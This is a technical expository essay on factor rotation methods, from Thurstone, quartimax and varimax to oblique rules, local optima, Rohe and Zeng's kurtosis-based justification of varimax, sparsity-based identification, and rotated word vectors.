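Thurstone tried to replace visual judgement with a formula as early as 1935. For each test, he multiplied the squared loadings together, and then he added up the products across tests. The total is zero exactly when every test has at least one zero loading, which is his first rule. But once a test has one zero loading, its other loadings have no effect on the total. Thurstone's procedure for minimising the total also did not work.

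In 1953 John Carroll, forty years before his survey of cognitive abilities, proposed a formula that did work. For each test, he multiplied the squared loadings on every pair of different factors and added the products. The sum over all tests, called quartimin, is zero if each test depends on a single factor. With orthogonal axes there is another way to write it. Rotation leaves the sum of a test's squared loadings unchanged, and the square of that sum is

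(Σⱼ λᵢⱼ²)² = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ⁴ + Σⱼ≠ₖ λᵢⱼ²λᵢₖ²,

where λᵢⱼ is the loading of test i on factor j. The left side is fixed, so making Carroll's products as small as possible is the same as making the fourth powers as large as possible:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢⱼ⁴.

Three other proposals from 1953 and 1954 led to the same solution by different reasoning, and the rule became known as quartimax.

The American psychologist Henry Kaiser found a bias in it. Quartimax simplifies each row of the table, so it favors one large loading per test, but nothing stops all the large loadings from ending up in the same column. The result is often a general factor. Kaiser (1958), in *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*, proposed simplifying the columns instead. For p tests, the varimax criterion is

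V = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ²)² ].

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in column j. It is large when some tests have high loadings on the factor and the rest have loadings near zero, and it is zero when all the squared loadings are equal. The first terms sum to Q/p over the columns, so varimax is quartimax with a penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the variance each factor explains. The total explained variance is fixed, so the penalty is smallest when all factors explain the same amount.

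In the general-and-contrast solution for the four tests, the squared loadings are 0.49 throughout the first column and 0.16 throughout the second, so V = 0. This is the lowest possible value. After a 45° turn, each column has two squared loadings of 0.605 and two of 0.045. Their mean is 0.325 and each differs from it by 0.28, so the variance is 0.28² = 0.078 per column and V is about 0.157. For any angle θ, if the general loadings are a and the contrast loadings are ±b,

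V = 2a²b² sin²2θ.

V is largest at 45° for any a and b. If the contrast loadings were only 0.1, tests of the same kind would correlate at 0.50 and tests of different kinds at 0.48, and hardly anyone would look for more than one ability. Varimax would still turn the axes by 45° and produce two uncorrelated factors, with each test loading 0.57 on one and 0.42 on the other. A factor on which all tests load equally adds nothing to V, so varimax splits a general factor by construction, and the absence of a general factor from a varimax solution is not evidence that there isn't one.

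Quartimax splits the general factor in the original example, as varimax does, because the 45° turn raises Q from 1.06 to 1.47. With contrast loadings of 0.1, the same turn lowers Q from 0.96 to 0.54, so quartimax keeps the general factor. The threshold between these outcomes is an angle of 45° between the arrows for the two kinds of test, which for general loadings of 0.7 means contrast loadings of about 0.29. With quartimax, the correlations at least influence whether there is a general factor, but there is no psychological reason to put the threshold at 45°.

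Kaiser also changed how the tests are weighted. Both rules use fourth powers of the loadings, so a test has more influence if the factors explain more of its variance. Psychologists call that share the test's communality, and a test with a communality of 0.6 has four times the influence of one with 0.3. To give the tests equal weight, Kaiser divided each test's loadings by the square root of its communality before rotating and multiplied them back afterwards. A commentary from Psychometrika, the journal that published his paper, quotes his admission that there was no rational basis for choosing among weighting schemes. He chose equal weights because he had no reason to choose anything else. All four tests in the example have a communality of 0.65, so the adjustment doesn't change the angle here.

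### Turning two factors at a time

With two factors, the best angle follows from a formula. With more, Kaiser's method improves one pair of factors at a time:

1. Divide each test's loadings by the square root of its communality.
2. Take two columns, with loadings xᵢ and yᵢ, and calculate uᵢ = xᵢ² − yᵢ² and vᵢ = 2xᵢyᵢ for every test.
3. Turn these two axes by the angle φ for which tan 4φ = 2 cov(u, v) / (var(u) − var(v)). The numerator and denominator have the signs of sin 4φ and cos 4φ, which tells the analyst which of the possible angles to use.
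4. Do the same for every other pair of columns, then calculate V.
5. Repeat the whole cycle until V stops rising, and undo the first step.

For the four tests, u is 0.33 in every row and v is 0.56 or −0.56. Because u is constant, its covariance with v is zero. The denominator is negative, so 4φ = 180° and φ = 45°. Each step rotates two columns by the angle that maximizes their contribution to V and leaves the other columns unchanged, so no step can lower V.

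Weide and Beauducel (2019), in *Varimax Rotation Based on Gradient Projection Is a Feasible Alternative to SPSS*, compared this procedure, which the statistics program SPSS uses, with gradient projection, a newer one that moves all the axes at once. Gradient projection takes a small step in the direction that improves the criterion fastest, then adjusts the result so that it is a valid rotation again. If the criterion has not improved, it halves the step. The method works for almost any smooth criterion, and for varimax the two procedures gave equal results under most conditions. In the example of the four tests, V is at its minimum at the general-and-contrast solution. The slope there is zero, so a gradient method that started exactly at that solution would stay there and return the worst position.

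John Caffrey, who suggested the name varimax, wrote the first program for it on an IBM 602A, and work that had taken months became quick. The program also made no use of the analyst's knowledge of the tests, which some psychologists welcomed as a gain in objectivity. Kaiser called the old graphical method scientific "nonsense". But in Browne's account, the programs also let people with little training in factor analysis accept whatever solution they got, and papers that used other rules had trouble getting past journal reviewers. Varimax is still the most popular rotation rule. When Weide and Beauducel searched Google Scholar in February 2019, they found about 203,000 results for it, against 43,100 for promax, the most popular oblique rule, and 6,050 for quartimax.

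### Kaiser's case for varimax

Kaiser's ultimate aim was what he called factorial invariance, rather than simple structure. He thought that a good rotation should give the same factors when the psychologist changes the set of tests. The idea is reasonable. If verbal ability is a trait of the pupils, its loadings on the old tests should not change when somebody adds another vocabulary test. Thurstone had objected to Spearman's general factor partly because it depended on which tests a psychologist chose.

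For tests that form two pure clusters, Kaiser proved that varimax has this property. Suppose that a fraction q of the tests in the example are verbal and the rest are arithmetical. Then

V = 8q(1 − q)a²b² sin²2θ.

The proportion of verbal tests changes the height of the varimax maximum but not its position. With ten more verbal tests like the first two, the varimax axes remain at 45°, but quartimax would now turn the axes by only about 32°. Its first axis would run almost exactly through the verbal tests, which would have loadings of about 0.81 on it, while the arithmetical tests would have loadings of 0.38. This is close to William Brown's reading, in which verbal ability is general intelligence, and it would result only from adding more vocabulary tests.

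Kiers (2016), in a *Psychometrika* commentary on Kaiser's paper, points out that the proof is weaker than it looks. It works because each column contains only two different values, so changing their proportions only multiplies the column's variance by a constant. The result fails with more than two clusters. Kiers also notes that minimizing V would give an equally invariant solution. In the example, that is the general-and-contrast solution, where V is zero whatever the mix of tests. So invariance, as Kaiser proved it, supports Spearman's general factor just as well as Thurstone's separate abilities.

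Kaiser also added tests one by one to a real battery and found that the loadings remained fairly stable for factors with enough tests. This is a single example, and stability doesn't show that the factors are the true ones, because an arbitrary convention can also give stable loadings. Kaiser had no proof that varimax finds the true factors. Rohe and Zeng proved much later that it does when the factors' distributions have heavy tails.

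### Rules for oblique axes

Programs for oblique rotation took longer to develop. Early ones applied their formulas to an intermediate table instead of the loadings that psychologists interpret. The correlations between factors tended to rise towards one during the calculation until two factors became the same, which Browne calls factor collapse.

Promax, from 1964, avoids the problem by starting with an orthogonal solution, usually varimax. It raises the loadings to a power, such as the fourth, while keeping their signs. This shrinks small loadings by a much larger factor than large ones. It then finds the oblique axes whose loadings come closest to this exaggerated pattern. For the four tests, the varimax loadings of 0.78 and 0.21 become 0.37 and 0.002, and the final small loadings are about 0.004, close to the zeros of the oblique solution. The analyst has to choose the power, which noticeably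 affects the result.

In 1966 Robert Jennrich and Paul Sampson found a way to minimise Carroll's quartimin directly on the loadings. The method, direct quartimin, is the usual form of the rule that programs call oblimin. Yates later revived Thurstone's failed formula as geomin. In Browne's version, the quantity to minimise is

Σᵢ [ Πⱼ (λᵢⱼ² + ε) ]^(1/m),

where Π stands for a product over the factors. The small constant ε, often 0.01, prevents one zero loading from making all the others irrelevant. Geomin is satisfied with one zero per test, as Thurstone's first rule requires, so with three factors it allows a test to depend on two of them. Quartimin reaches zero only if every test depends on one factor at most.

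Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings Using Lp Losses and Related Inference Problems*, propose a simpler measure, the sum of the absolute loadings, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1 (p here is not the number of tests). They prove that, under certain conditions, the rotated loadings converge to the true ones as the sample grows if the true loadings are sparse. Whether they are sparse depends on the abilities and tests in question.

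With p = 1, the measure resembles the usual sparse autoencoder penalty, but that penalty applies to the counterpart of factor scores, not to the loadings. It favors few active features for each input, while Liu and colleagues look for few factors behind each test. A set of axes can satisfy either condition without satisfying the other.

For the four tests, the oblique rules all prefer the same solution. Lower values are simpler:

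| Quantity to minimise | General and contrast | Turned by 45° | Oblique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimin | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Geomin with ε = 0.01 | 1.17 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Sum of absolute loadings | 4.40 | 3.96 | 3.22 |

Crawford and Ferguson (1970), in *A General Rotation Criterion and Its Use in Orthogonal Rotation*, showed that several of these rules are settings of a single dial. In Browne's notation, their family minimises

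(1 − κ) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ₖ λᵢⱼ²λᵢₖ² + κ Σⱼ Σᵢ≠ₕ λᵢⱼ²λₕⱼ².

The first sum measures the complexity of the rows and is smallest when each test loads on one factor. The second measures the complexity of the columns and is smallest when each factor affects one test. Setting κ = 0 gives quartimax for orthogonal axes and quartimin for oblique ones. With p tests, κ = 1/p gives varimax for orthogonal axes, and κ = 1 spreads the variance over all the factors. Although the weight 1/p is small, the second sum has many more terms, so with 24 tests and four factors it makes up a quarter of the total if all the loadings are equal. No member of the family can make factors collapse into one another, but Kaiser's original formula can if an analyst applies it to oblique axes.

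### Different factors from the same tests

Crawford and Ferguson compared the settings by rotating the same four factors from 24 psychological tests taken by 145 people. They also had a solution that the statistician Harry Harman had found by judgment. Parsimax, one of their own proposals, gives the row and column sums equal weight after adjusting for the number of terms in each.

| Rotation | Variance explained by each factor | Loadings below 0.10, out of 96 | Of these, on the first factor |
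|---|---|---|---|
| Harman's judgment | 3.43, 2.92, 2.68, 2.36 | 15 | 5 |
| Quartimax | 6.25, 2.06, 1.76, 1.32 | 34 | 0 |
| Varimax | 3.50, 3.08, 2.44, 2.36 | 20 | 3 |
| Parsimax | 3.59, 2.75, 2.68, 2.36 | 16 | 3 |

The variances in each row add up to about 11.4. A psychologist would report a general ability that accounts for 55% of the explained variance, plus three minor ones, if they used quartimax, but four abilities of roughly similar importance if they used varimax.

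Quartimax produced by far the most near-zero loadings, so by that count its solution is the simplest. Crawford and Ferguson preferred the other rules because those spread the small loadings over all the factors and came closer to Harman's solution. They considered quartimax less useful for most problems because it tends to produce a general factor. But Spearman and Thurstone disagreed about whether there is a general factor, and a follower of Spearman could cite the same table in favor of quartimax. Simplicity does not settle that disagreement, since the two sides can mean different things by it.

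The rules agree much better when the axes can be oblique and most tests each depend on one factor. Browne applied four oblique rules to the same 24 tests and got similar patterns from all of them. In the solution he prints, the correlations between factors range from 0.41 to 0.52, so the general factor that quartimax produces appears instead as correlations between the abilities.

Another of Browne's cases is less reassuring. He analysed data from 763 people on 16 tests, which a psychologist had chosen to measure eight abilities with two tests each. Geomin and an oblique relative of varimax gave nearly the same factors. He then analysed the 16 tests as part of a battery of 33, with data from a smaller group. The two rules agreed less well, and the factors for reasoning and long-term retrieval seemed to have changed. Both the people and the tests were different, so it isn't clear which was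 responsible, but Kaiser wanted to avoid this kind of instability. Sass and Schmitt compared several rules in 2010 and likewise concluded that loadings and correlations between factors can vary substantially with the rule, depending on how complex the true pattern is.

Agreement among rules may also be partly circular. Yates suspected that psychologists had come to favor tests of a single ability because the available rules work well only with such tests. If so, the many test batteries with a clean simple structure partly reflect how psychologists choose tests, and are weaker evidence that the mind is organised that way.

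### Local optima

A rotation rule can give an analyst more than one answer. With two factors, varimax has a single best position, because V rises and falls in a regular wave that repeats every 90° as the axes turn, and a 90° turn only swaps the factors and reverses a sign. With three or more factors, a program can stop at a local optimum (or a local minimum, if the rule minimises complexity), which is a position that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. A program that starts from different axes may stop at a different local optimum.

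Nguyen and Waller (2023), in *Local Minima and Factor Rotations in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, simulated 16,000 data sets and performed more than 57 million rotations to find out how often rotation reaches a local solution. They tested varimax, oblimin, a rule based on entropy, and geomin with both orthogonal and oblique axes. All five reached local solutions under some conditions, and the two forms of geomin did so most often.

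In *Multiple Local Solutions and Geomin Rotation*, Hattori, Zhang and Preacher (2017) rotated four factors from the 24 tests and found that the number of geomin solutions depended heavily on ε. With ε at 0.01 or 0.02, all 100 random starts led to the same solution. With ε at 0.001 there were 12 local solutions, and at 0.0001 there were 83. A very small ε hardly repairs the flaw in Thurstone's formula, because a single zero loading still leaves a test's other loadings almost free to vary. An analyst who treats ε as a technical detail could therefore report one of dozens of solutions without knowing that the others exist.

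The usual remedy is to repeat the rotation from many random positions. Weide and Beauducel recommend at least 10 starts for varimax, and found that extra starts helped when the data contained two simple structures of nearly equal strength. For geomin, Hattori and colleagues judged 100 starts sufficient, while the program Mplus uses 30 by default. Bernaards, in *Assessing Local Minima in Factor Rotation*, a guide to rotation software, advises 100 or more for rules that are prone to local minima and at least 500 for a thorough analysis. In one of the guide's examples, a questionnaire about climate-friendly shopping, oblimin reached the same solution from all 200 starts. Simplimax, which aims for a set number of small loadings, found 16 different minima, and only two of the 200 starts reached the best one. A related problem occurs with sparse autoencoders when training from a different random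 start produces different latents.

Using more starts makes the analyst more likely to find the solution with the best score, but that solution may not be the right one. When Nguyen and Waller's rotations produced several solutions, the one closest to the true loadings was typically the one with the most loadings near zero, not the one with the lowest complexity. Psychologists call the number of near-zero loadings the hyperplane count. The statistics package *psych* now uses this count to help choose among solutions, according to its documentation from the Personality Project. The count can be a good guide only if the true pattern has many zeros, so it depends on Thurstone's assumption as much as the formulas do. Hattori and colleagues also found that the best solution for a whole population may correspond to only a local optimum in a sample.

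In 1992 the psychologist William Rozeboom argued that local minima help more than they hurt, and that an analyst should examine the different solutions as alternative descriptions of the tests instead of discarding all but one. Browne's results support Rozeboom. He tried nine combinations of rule and type of axes on artificial data that Thurstone had constructed from three known dimensions. Three of the combinations always converged to a single solution, which was wrong in each case. Each combination with several minima had one that matched the known dimensions, but that minimum had the best score in only one case. Browne could identify the matching minimum because he knew how Thurstone had made the data.

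## Newspaper text and word vectors: when rotation recovers hidden factors

Kaiser had no proof for varimax, and one seemed impossible because Anderson and Rubin had shown in 1956 that the data cannot determine the axes when the factors are Gaussian. Textbooks repeated this result but still recommended rotation because it made the factors easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng resolved the conflict by dropping the assumption that the factors are Gaussian. They also tried varimax on 300,000 newspaper articles.

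### Why only Gaussian factors hide their axes

Their argument starts from Maxwell's theorem, which dates from 1860. Suppose that two independent factors have the same smooth density f, so that their joint density at the point (x, y) is f(x)f(y). If the cloud of points looks the same from every angle, this product can depend only on the distance from the centre:

f(x)f(y) = h(x² + y²).

Setting y = 0 gives h(x²) = f(x)f(0). Now write φ(x²) for log(f(x)/f(0)), and the equation becomes

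φ(x²) + φ(y²) = φ(x² + y²).

The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through the origin. So log f(x) is a constant minus a multiple of x², which makes f Gaussian. If the independent factors have any other distribution, their cloud has corners, spikes or flat sides that an analyst can use to find the axes.

Independent component analysis, or ICA, does this directly. It first rescales the data so that every direction has variance one, which leaves no further information in the correlations. Then it rotates the axes until the values along them are as non-Gaussian as possible. A mixture of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are good candidates for the original factors.

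One measure of distance from a Gaussian is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and variables with a higher value are leptokurtic. Take independent factors with variance one and kurtoses κ₁, κ₂ and so on, and mix them with weights aⱼ whose squares add up to one. The mixture has kurtosis

3 + Σⱼ aⱼ⁴(κⱼ − 3).

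If two factors have the same kurtosis κ and an analyst turns the axes by an angle θ away from them, the kurtoses along the two new axes add up to

2κ − (κ − 3) sin² 2θ.

Varimax maximizes this sum when an analyst applies it to factor scores instead of loadings. Every column of scores has variance one under any rotation, so the penalty that separates varimax from quartimax is constant, and only the fourth powers affect which rotation is chosen. For example, a factor that is either present (1) or absent (0), and is present with probability p, has kurtosis 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3.

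| Two independent factors | Kurtosis of each | Sum on the true axes | Sum after a 45° turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present half the time (p = 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Present a tenth of the time (p = 0.1) | 8.1 | 16.2 | 11.1 |

Varimax finds the true axes for the rare factors, but it scores all rotations of the Gaussian factors equally. For the two factors that are each present half the time, it gives axes as far from the true ones as possible. The four combinations of these factors lie at the corners of a square, and the varimax axes run along its diagonals. Measured from the centre, every point then has a zero on one axis, whereas no point has a zero on the true axes. The sparsest description of these data is therefore wrong, and even unlimited data would not correct it.

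In the published discussion of Rohe and Zeng's paper, Kaizheng Wang gave a similar example with one Gaussian factor and one that is always 1 or −1. Varimax again turns the axes by 45°. In the same discussion, Peter Bickel and colleagues pointed out that FastICA, a popular ICA program, can maximize the sum of the squared differences between each factor's kurtosis and 3, which works for light tails as well as heavy ones. For the factors that are present half the time, this sum is 8 on the true axes and 2 after the turn, so the axes can be recovered, but not with varimax.

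### What Rohe and Zeng proved

Their model describes a table A with n rows and d columns, such as articles and words. The expected value of the table is

E[A] = ZBYᵀ.

Each row of Z holds one article's scores on k hidden factors, and each row of Y holds one word's loadings. B is a k × k matrix that links the two sets of factors. The basic method has three steps:

1. Subtract the row and column averages from A.
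2. Calculate the first k principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary most, for the rows and for the columns.
3. Apply varimax separately to the row components and to the column components.

Principal components are not usually the factors themselves. In the absence of noise, they are the factors after the analyst has removed their means and correlations and turned them by an unknown rotation. The second step therefore finds the right space, and varimax has to undo the rotation. Rohe and Zeng prove that it does if

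- the rows of Z are independent draws from the same distribution,
- the k factors within a row are independent of one another,
- each factor has variance one, which is only a choice of units, and
- each factor is leptokurtic.

Rotation recovers the factors in an arbitrary order and with arbitrary signs. The main theorem covers noisy data. As the numbers of articles and words grow together, the estimated scores of every article converge on the true ones, provided that the noise is not too heavy-tailed and that the number of different words per article grows faster than (log n)^11.1, where n is the number of articles. For 300,000 articles, (log n)^11.1 is over a trillion, so the theorem describes a limit and can't guarantee accuracy for a real newspaper.

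Another of their theorems connects heavy tails with Thurstone's zeros. Any variable that equals zero with probability above 5/6 but below 1 is leptokurtic, as long as its kurtosis exists. To see why, let X be such a variable and let D be X minus an independent copy of X. Then D has mean zero and is nonzero with some probability r, which is less than 2 × 1/6, or 1/3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (E[D²])² ≤ r E[D⁴], so the kurtosis of D is at least 1/r, which is more than 3. Subtracting an independent copy halves the gap between a variable's kurtosis and 3 without changing its sign, so the kurtosis of X is also above 3. A variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 is leptokurtic if it equals zero with probability above 0.79.

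This gives Thurstone's search for zeros a justification he didn't have. He thought of simple structure as a property of a solution, whereas Rohe and Zeng treat the factors as random variables with true axes that an analyst can estimate. In their account, many zeros on the rotated axes are a sign that the factors are leptokurtic, as varimax requires.

Heavy tails are not enough to identify the factors unless the factors are also independent. Suppose that the scores of all articles are Gaussian, but half the articles are much longer and have scores three times as large on every factor. The factors are uncorrelated but not independent, because a large score on one makes a large score on another more likely. The kurtosis is about 4.9 along every axis, whether or not the axis matches a true factor, and the cloud of scores is still perfectly round, so the data contain no information about which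 axes are the true ones. An analyst who looked only at the kurtosis would wrongly expect rotation to recover the factors.

Thurstone's plots are a better check in this respect. He called a structure "compelling" if the plot for every pair of factors had most of its points in two radial streaks or near the origin, and few anywhere else. A round cloud has no streaks, however heavy its tails. Thurstone wrote that no placement of the axes on such a figure is convincing unless an interpretation happens to seem right.

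### Three hundred thousand articles

In the 2020 version of their paper, Rohe and Zeng applied the method to 300,000 articles from the New York Times. Their table had a row for each article and a column for each of 102,660 words, with a 1 if the article contained the word and a 0 if not. Only about one entry in a thousand was a 1. Some articles and words had thousands of times more 1s than others, so Rohe and Zeng first divided each entry by a measure of the article's length and the word's frequency. This reduces the effect of article length, though it may not remove it.

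Rohe and Zeng calculated 50 principal components and discarded twelve because a few articles dominated them. Such components can mislead any rule based on fourth powers. A factor present in only one of 300,000 articles has a kurtosis of about 300,000, so varimax would favor it strongly even if it were noise. The strengths of the remaining 38 components dropped noticeably after the eighth, and they kept the first eight.

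Before rotation, the plots of one component against another had radial streaks at an angle to the axes, so an article far out along a streak had a large score on both components. After varimax, the streaks lay along the axes, and an article with a large score on one factor usually had a score near zero on the other. Rotation can't change the shape of a cloud of points, so varimax did not create the streaks, and they are evidence against Gaussian factors that doesn't depend on it. The plots exaggerate the streaks somewhat, because each shows only 5,000 articles, and Rohe and Zeng gave articles far from the centre a higher chance of selection.

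For the 2023 version, Rohe and Zeng replaced the newspaper text with citations among 22,688 academic journals. A matrix entry was 1 if one journal's papers cited another's more than five times in a sample of 5% of all citations. With ten factors, the journals sorted into broad areas such as medicine, psychology, geology, economics and dentistry. Rohe and Zeng named the areas from words in the journals' titles, which the method had not used. This is better evidence than names based on the citations, because meaningless axes would not be expected to match the titles.

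The number of factors affected the result, though. With ten factors, three leading statistics journals had their largest loadings on the factors for computing and economics, and the *Annals of Probability* belonged with mathematics. With 50 factors, all four shared a factor for probability and statistics. With 100, that factor split in two. Each set of axes made sense, and Rohe and Zeng concluded that there is no single correct number. They also advised against relying much on a drop in the strengths of the components, the method they had used to choose eight factors for the newspaper. An analyst still has to choose the number of factors before heavy tails can determine the rotation.

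The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since medicine and psychology share journals. In the plot of those two factors, the streaks were slightly more than a right angle apart, so no pair of perpendicular axes could follow both exactly. Rohe and Zeng report that the method copes well with such correlations in practice, and note that independence is sufficient for their proof but may not be necessary. They quote Kaiser, who in 1970 compared the factors from a similar method with those from a version that allowed the factors to be correlated. Over 40 or 50 studies, the average correlation between the two versions was 0.99, so the change made little difference, although this agreement doesn't show that either version was correct.

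### Simple loadings and simple scores

Thurstone and Kaiser wanted simple loadings, where each test depends on only a few abilities. The theorem about Z concerns scores instead, and applies when, for example, each article covers only a few topics. Peter Hoff, who opened the discussion of Rohe and Zeng's paper, described this as the difference between traditional factor analysis, which focuses mainly on loadings, and ICA, which focuses on the factors themselves.

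Loadings can be simple when scores are not, as when each mental test draws on one ability but every pupil has a moderate amount of all of them. The reverse happens when several microphones record a room where only one or two people speak at a time. The scores are simple because most voices are silent at any moment, but the loadings have no zeros because every microphone picks up every voice.

The four-test example shows that simple loadings and simple scores can require different axes. Suppose that general ability and the leaning towards words are the true factors, that they are independent and each have a kurtosis of 6, and that there are enough tests of the two kinds to determine the scores. Varimax applied to the scores keeps the general factor, because the kurtoses add up to 12 on the true axes and to only 9 after a 45° turn. Varimax applied to the loadings from the same data turns the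 axes by 45° and removes the general factor. Only the scores give the correct answer, because they reflect how the abilities are distributed among pupils, which can't be worked out from the correlations between tests.

Rohe and Zeng's theorem supports an ordinary varimax solution in psychology only if the loadings behave like independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. The theorem can apply to loadings because the model treats rows and columns alike. The assumption about their distribution may be reasonable for 100,000 words, but it is harder to believe for 24 tests that a psychologist picked to cover four abilities.

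Because Rohe and Zeng rotate the rows and columns separately, their method can be used to compare the two kinds of simplicity. If both lead to the same factors, each row factor should connect mainly with one column factor, and B should be nearly diagonal. For the journals, one rotation used the citations they gave and the other used the citations they received, and both identified the same academic areas. B was hard to read at first, but it had a clear diagonal once Rohe and Zeng recalculated it with all negative scores and loadings set to zero. They defend this step by noting that the largest values were all positive. The agreement between the rotations is good evidence for the academic areas, since neither used the other's result.

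### Weak kurtosis and many factors

Real data are limited, so a kurtosis only slightly above 3 is hard to detect. Marianna Pensky simulated this for the discussion of Rohe and Zeng's paper. She generated noise-free data tables from two factors whose scores followed t distributions, which are bell-shaped but have heavier tails than a Gaussian. This table shows the typical error in an estimated score when the true scores have a standard deviation of one.

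| Kurtosis of the factors | Error with 100 rows | Error with 500 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 3.5 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 3.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

When the kurtosis was 9, using five times as many rows cut the error by more than half. When it was 3.25, the extra rows hardly helped, and the error in the loadings rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Because there was no noise, almost any rotation would have reproduced the table perfectly while giving the wrong scores. An analyst therefore can't tell from a good fit that the kurtosis is too weak to identify the right rotation.

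Varimax also needs more observations when there are more factors. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference"*, studied k independent factors with the same kurtosis, assuming that the analyst observes their scores exactly except for an unknown rotation. They proved that the number of observations, n, has to grow at least as fast as k². With fewer, varimax almost certainly returns axes that are far from the true ones. If the kurtosis is fixed, slightly more than k² observations are enough, up to a factor of log² n. As the kurtosis approaches 3, the number their proof requires grows without limit.

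The reason is a form of overfitting. With k factors, each observation lies about √k from the centre. An axis through one observation gives it a score of √k, whose fourth power is k². An analyst can draw about k/2 such axes through different observations, nearly at right angles, and together they add roughly k³ to the varimax criterion. The advantage of the true axes is about (κ − 3)nk. If n is well below k², the false axes score higher on the criterion, and each appears to be a sparse, heavy-tailed factor.

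For eight factors, k² is 64, so the number of newspaper articles is far above the limit. For 300 factors, k² is 90,000. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so these figures give only the rough scale. But they show why a method that works for a few topics may fail for hundreds of features if the number of inputs doesn't grow much faster than the number of features.

### Rotation towards zero loadings

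Economists have used the loadings to resolve the indeterminacy. *Identification Through Sparsity in Factor Models* (Freyaldenhoven, 2020) relies on the key assumption that some factors are local, meaning that they affect only some of the variables. For example, a shock to the steel industry moves the share prices of some firms and not others. A mixture of two local factors affects every variable that either of them does, so it generally has fewer zero loadings. The true loadings are then the ones with the most zeros.

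Counting zeros is impractical with estimated loadings, which are almost never exactly zero. Freyaldenhoven instead minimises the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute loadings, while holding the sum of their squares constant. One simulation had 207 variables and two factors. Each factor affected 120 variables, including 33 that depended on both. Principal components gave two mixtures of the factors, with no visible pattern of zeros. When Freyaldenhoven rotated an axis through the plane of those components, the L1 norm had two minima, both close to the true loadings.

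The proof does not use kurtosis, so it works even for Gaussian factors. This does not contradict Anderson and Rubin, because their result does not assume sparse loadings. But the method can't find a factor that affects every variable, which is what Spearman thought general intelligence was.

Freyaldenhoven also offers a test of whether local factors exist. The test counts the small loadings in the sparsest rotation and compares that count with the number expected if the true loadings had no zeros. The test gave strong evidence of local factors in daily stock returns and in economic indicators for the United States. Researchers can therefore check sparsity against data, whereas Thurstone could only recommend it.

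Freyaldenhoven's test assumes that the loadings on different factors are not proportional to one another over a large share of the variables. The four-test example violates this assumption. The general-and-contrast solution has no zeros, but its two columns are proportional within each kind of mental test, so an oblique rotation produces four zeros out of eight loadings. With hundreds of mental tests of the same two kinds, Freyaldenhoven's test would indicate local factors even if general ability and a contrast were the real causes. Psychologists often choose mental tests that fall into such clusters, so a positive result would be less informative for them than for economists.

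Even when the true loadings are sparse, the usual rotation rules may miss them slightly. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the smoothness of varimax and most other rules. Suppose that ten tests load 1 on verbal ability only, ten load 1 on arithmetical ability only, and five word problems have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 on the two abilities. A small turn of the axes hardly changes the fourth powers of the first twenty tests' loadings, because it barely alters a loading of 1 and the fourth power of a loading near 0 is tiny, but it does change the fourth powers for the word problems. Varimax without Kaiser's weighting therefore settles about 1.8° from the true axes, and every true zero becomes a loading of about 0.03 in size.

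A bias of 0.03 is negligible for naming the factors, but it matters for a confidence interval, because testing more pupils reduces the sampling error and not the bias. With 10,000 pupils, the sampling error might be 0.01, and a 95% interval would exclude the true value of zero. The size of the bias depends on the unknown true loadings, and Cui and colleagues argue that no correction based on the data can remove it.

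The L1 norm has a sharp corner at zero, so it penalizes small turns away from true zeros. In the word-problem example, minimizing it keeps the true axes. But the norm also depends on the size of the large loadings, and Cui and colleagues show that it too can be biased for some sparse tables. Freyaldenhoven's proof requires a balance among the loadings that not every sparse table has.

Cui and colleagues propose a rule called Folomin, which keeps the sharp corner but becomes flat above a threshold, so that large loadings have no influence. The factors may be correlated. For each factor, the tests that depend on it alone must outnumber those that point in any other single direction, as the ten pure tests outnumber the five word problems. Under this condition and some technical ones, in large samples the loadings are as precise as if the analyst knew everyone's factor scores. An analyst can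 then put a valid confidence interval around a rotated loading. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so if the pure tests do not outnumber the others in this way, it can be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

### Word vectors

Researchers have also rotated representations learned from text. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, which a program adjusts until words from similar contexts have similar lists. In the popular methods skip-gram and GloVe, the training objective depends on products between word vectors and context vectors. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change these products, so it doesn't change the objective, just as rotating factors doesn't change the correlations between mental tests. There is therefore little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something.

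Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and Their Interpretability*, applied rotation methods from psychology to trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors. They compared the results with the original vectors and with sparse vectors, which are longer and mostly zeros. The rotated vectors were easier to interpret than either and performed as well as the originals. Orthogonal rotations partly guarantee this performance because they preserve the angles between word vectors. Making vectors sparse by other means changes those angles and can lose information.

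Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) used ICA instead, in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*. They rescaled the vectors to variance one in every direction and then looked for the least Gaussian axes. Many of these axes had a recognisable theme, and a word typically had large values on only a few axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared the axes across languages (using words and their translations), across training methods, and between text and image models, and found many that corresponded.

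The match between languages is better evidence than readability, because arbitrary axes would not match between separately trained models. But it does not prove that the axes are the true factors. ICA depends only on the shape of the cloud, so if the clouds for English and Spanish have nearly the same shape, it will find nearly the same axes in both, whether or not its assumptions hold. In the example of two factors that are each present half the time, varimax would make the same 45° error in every language. The match does show that the clouds share a non-Gaussian shape, which determines the axes well enough for ICA to find them repeatedly.

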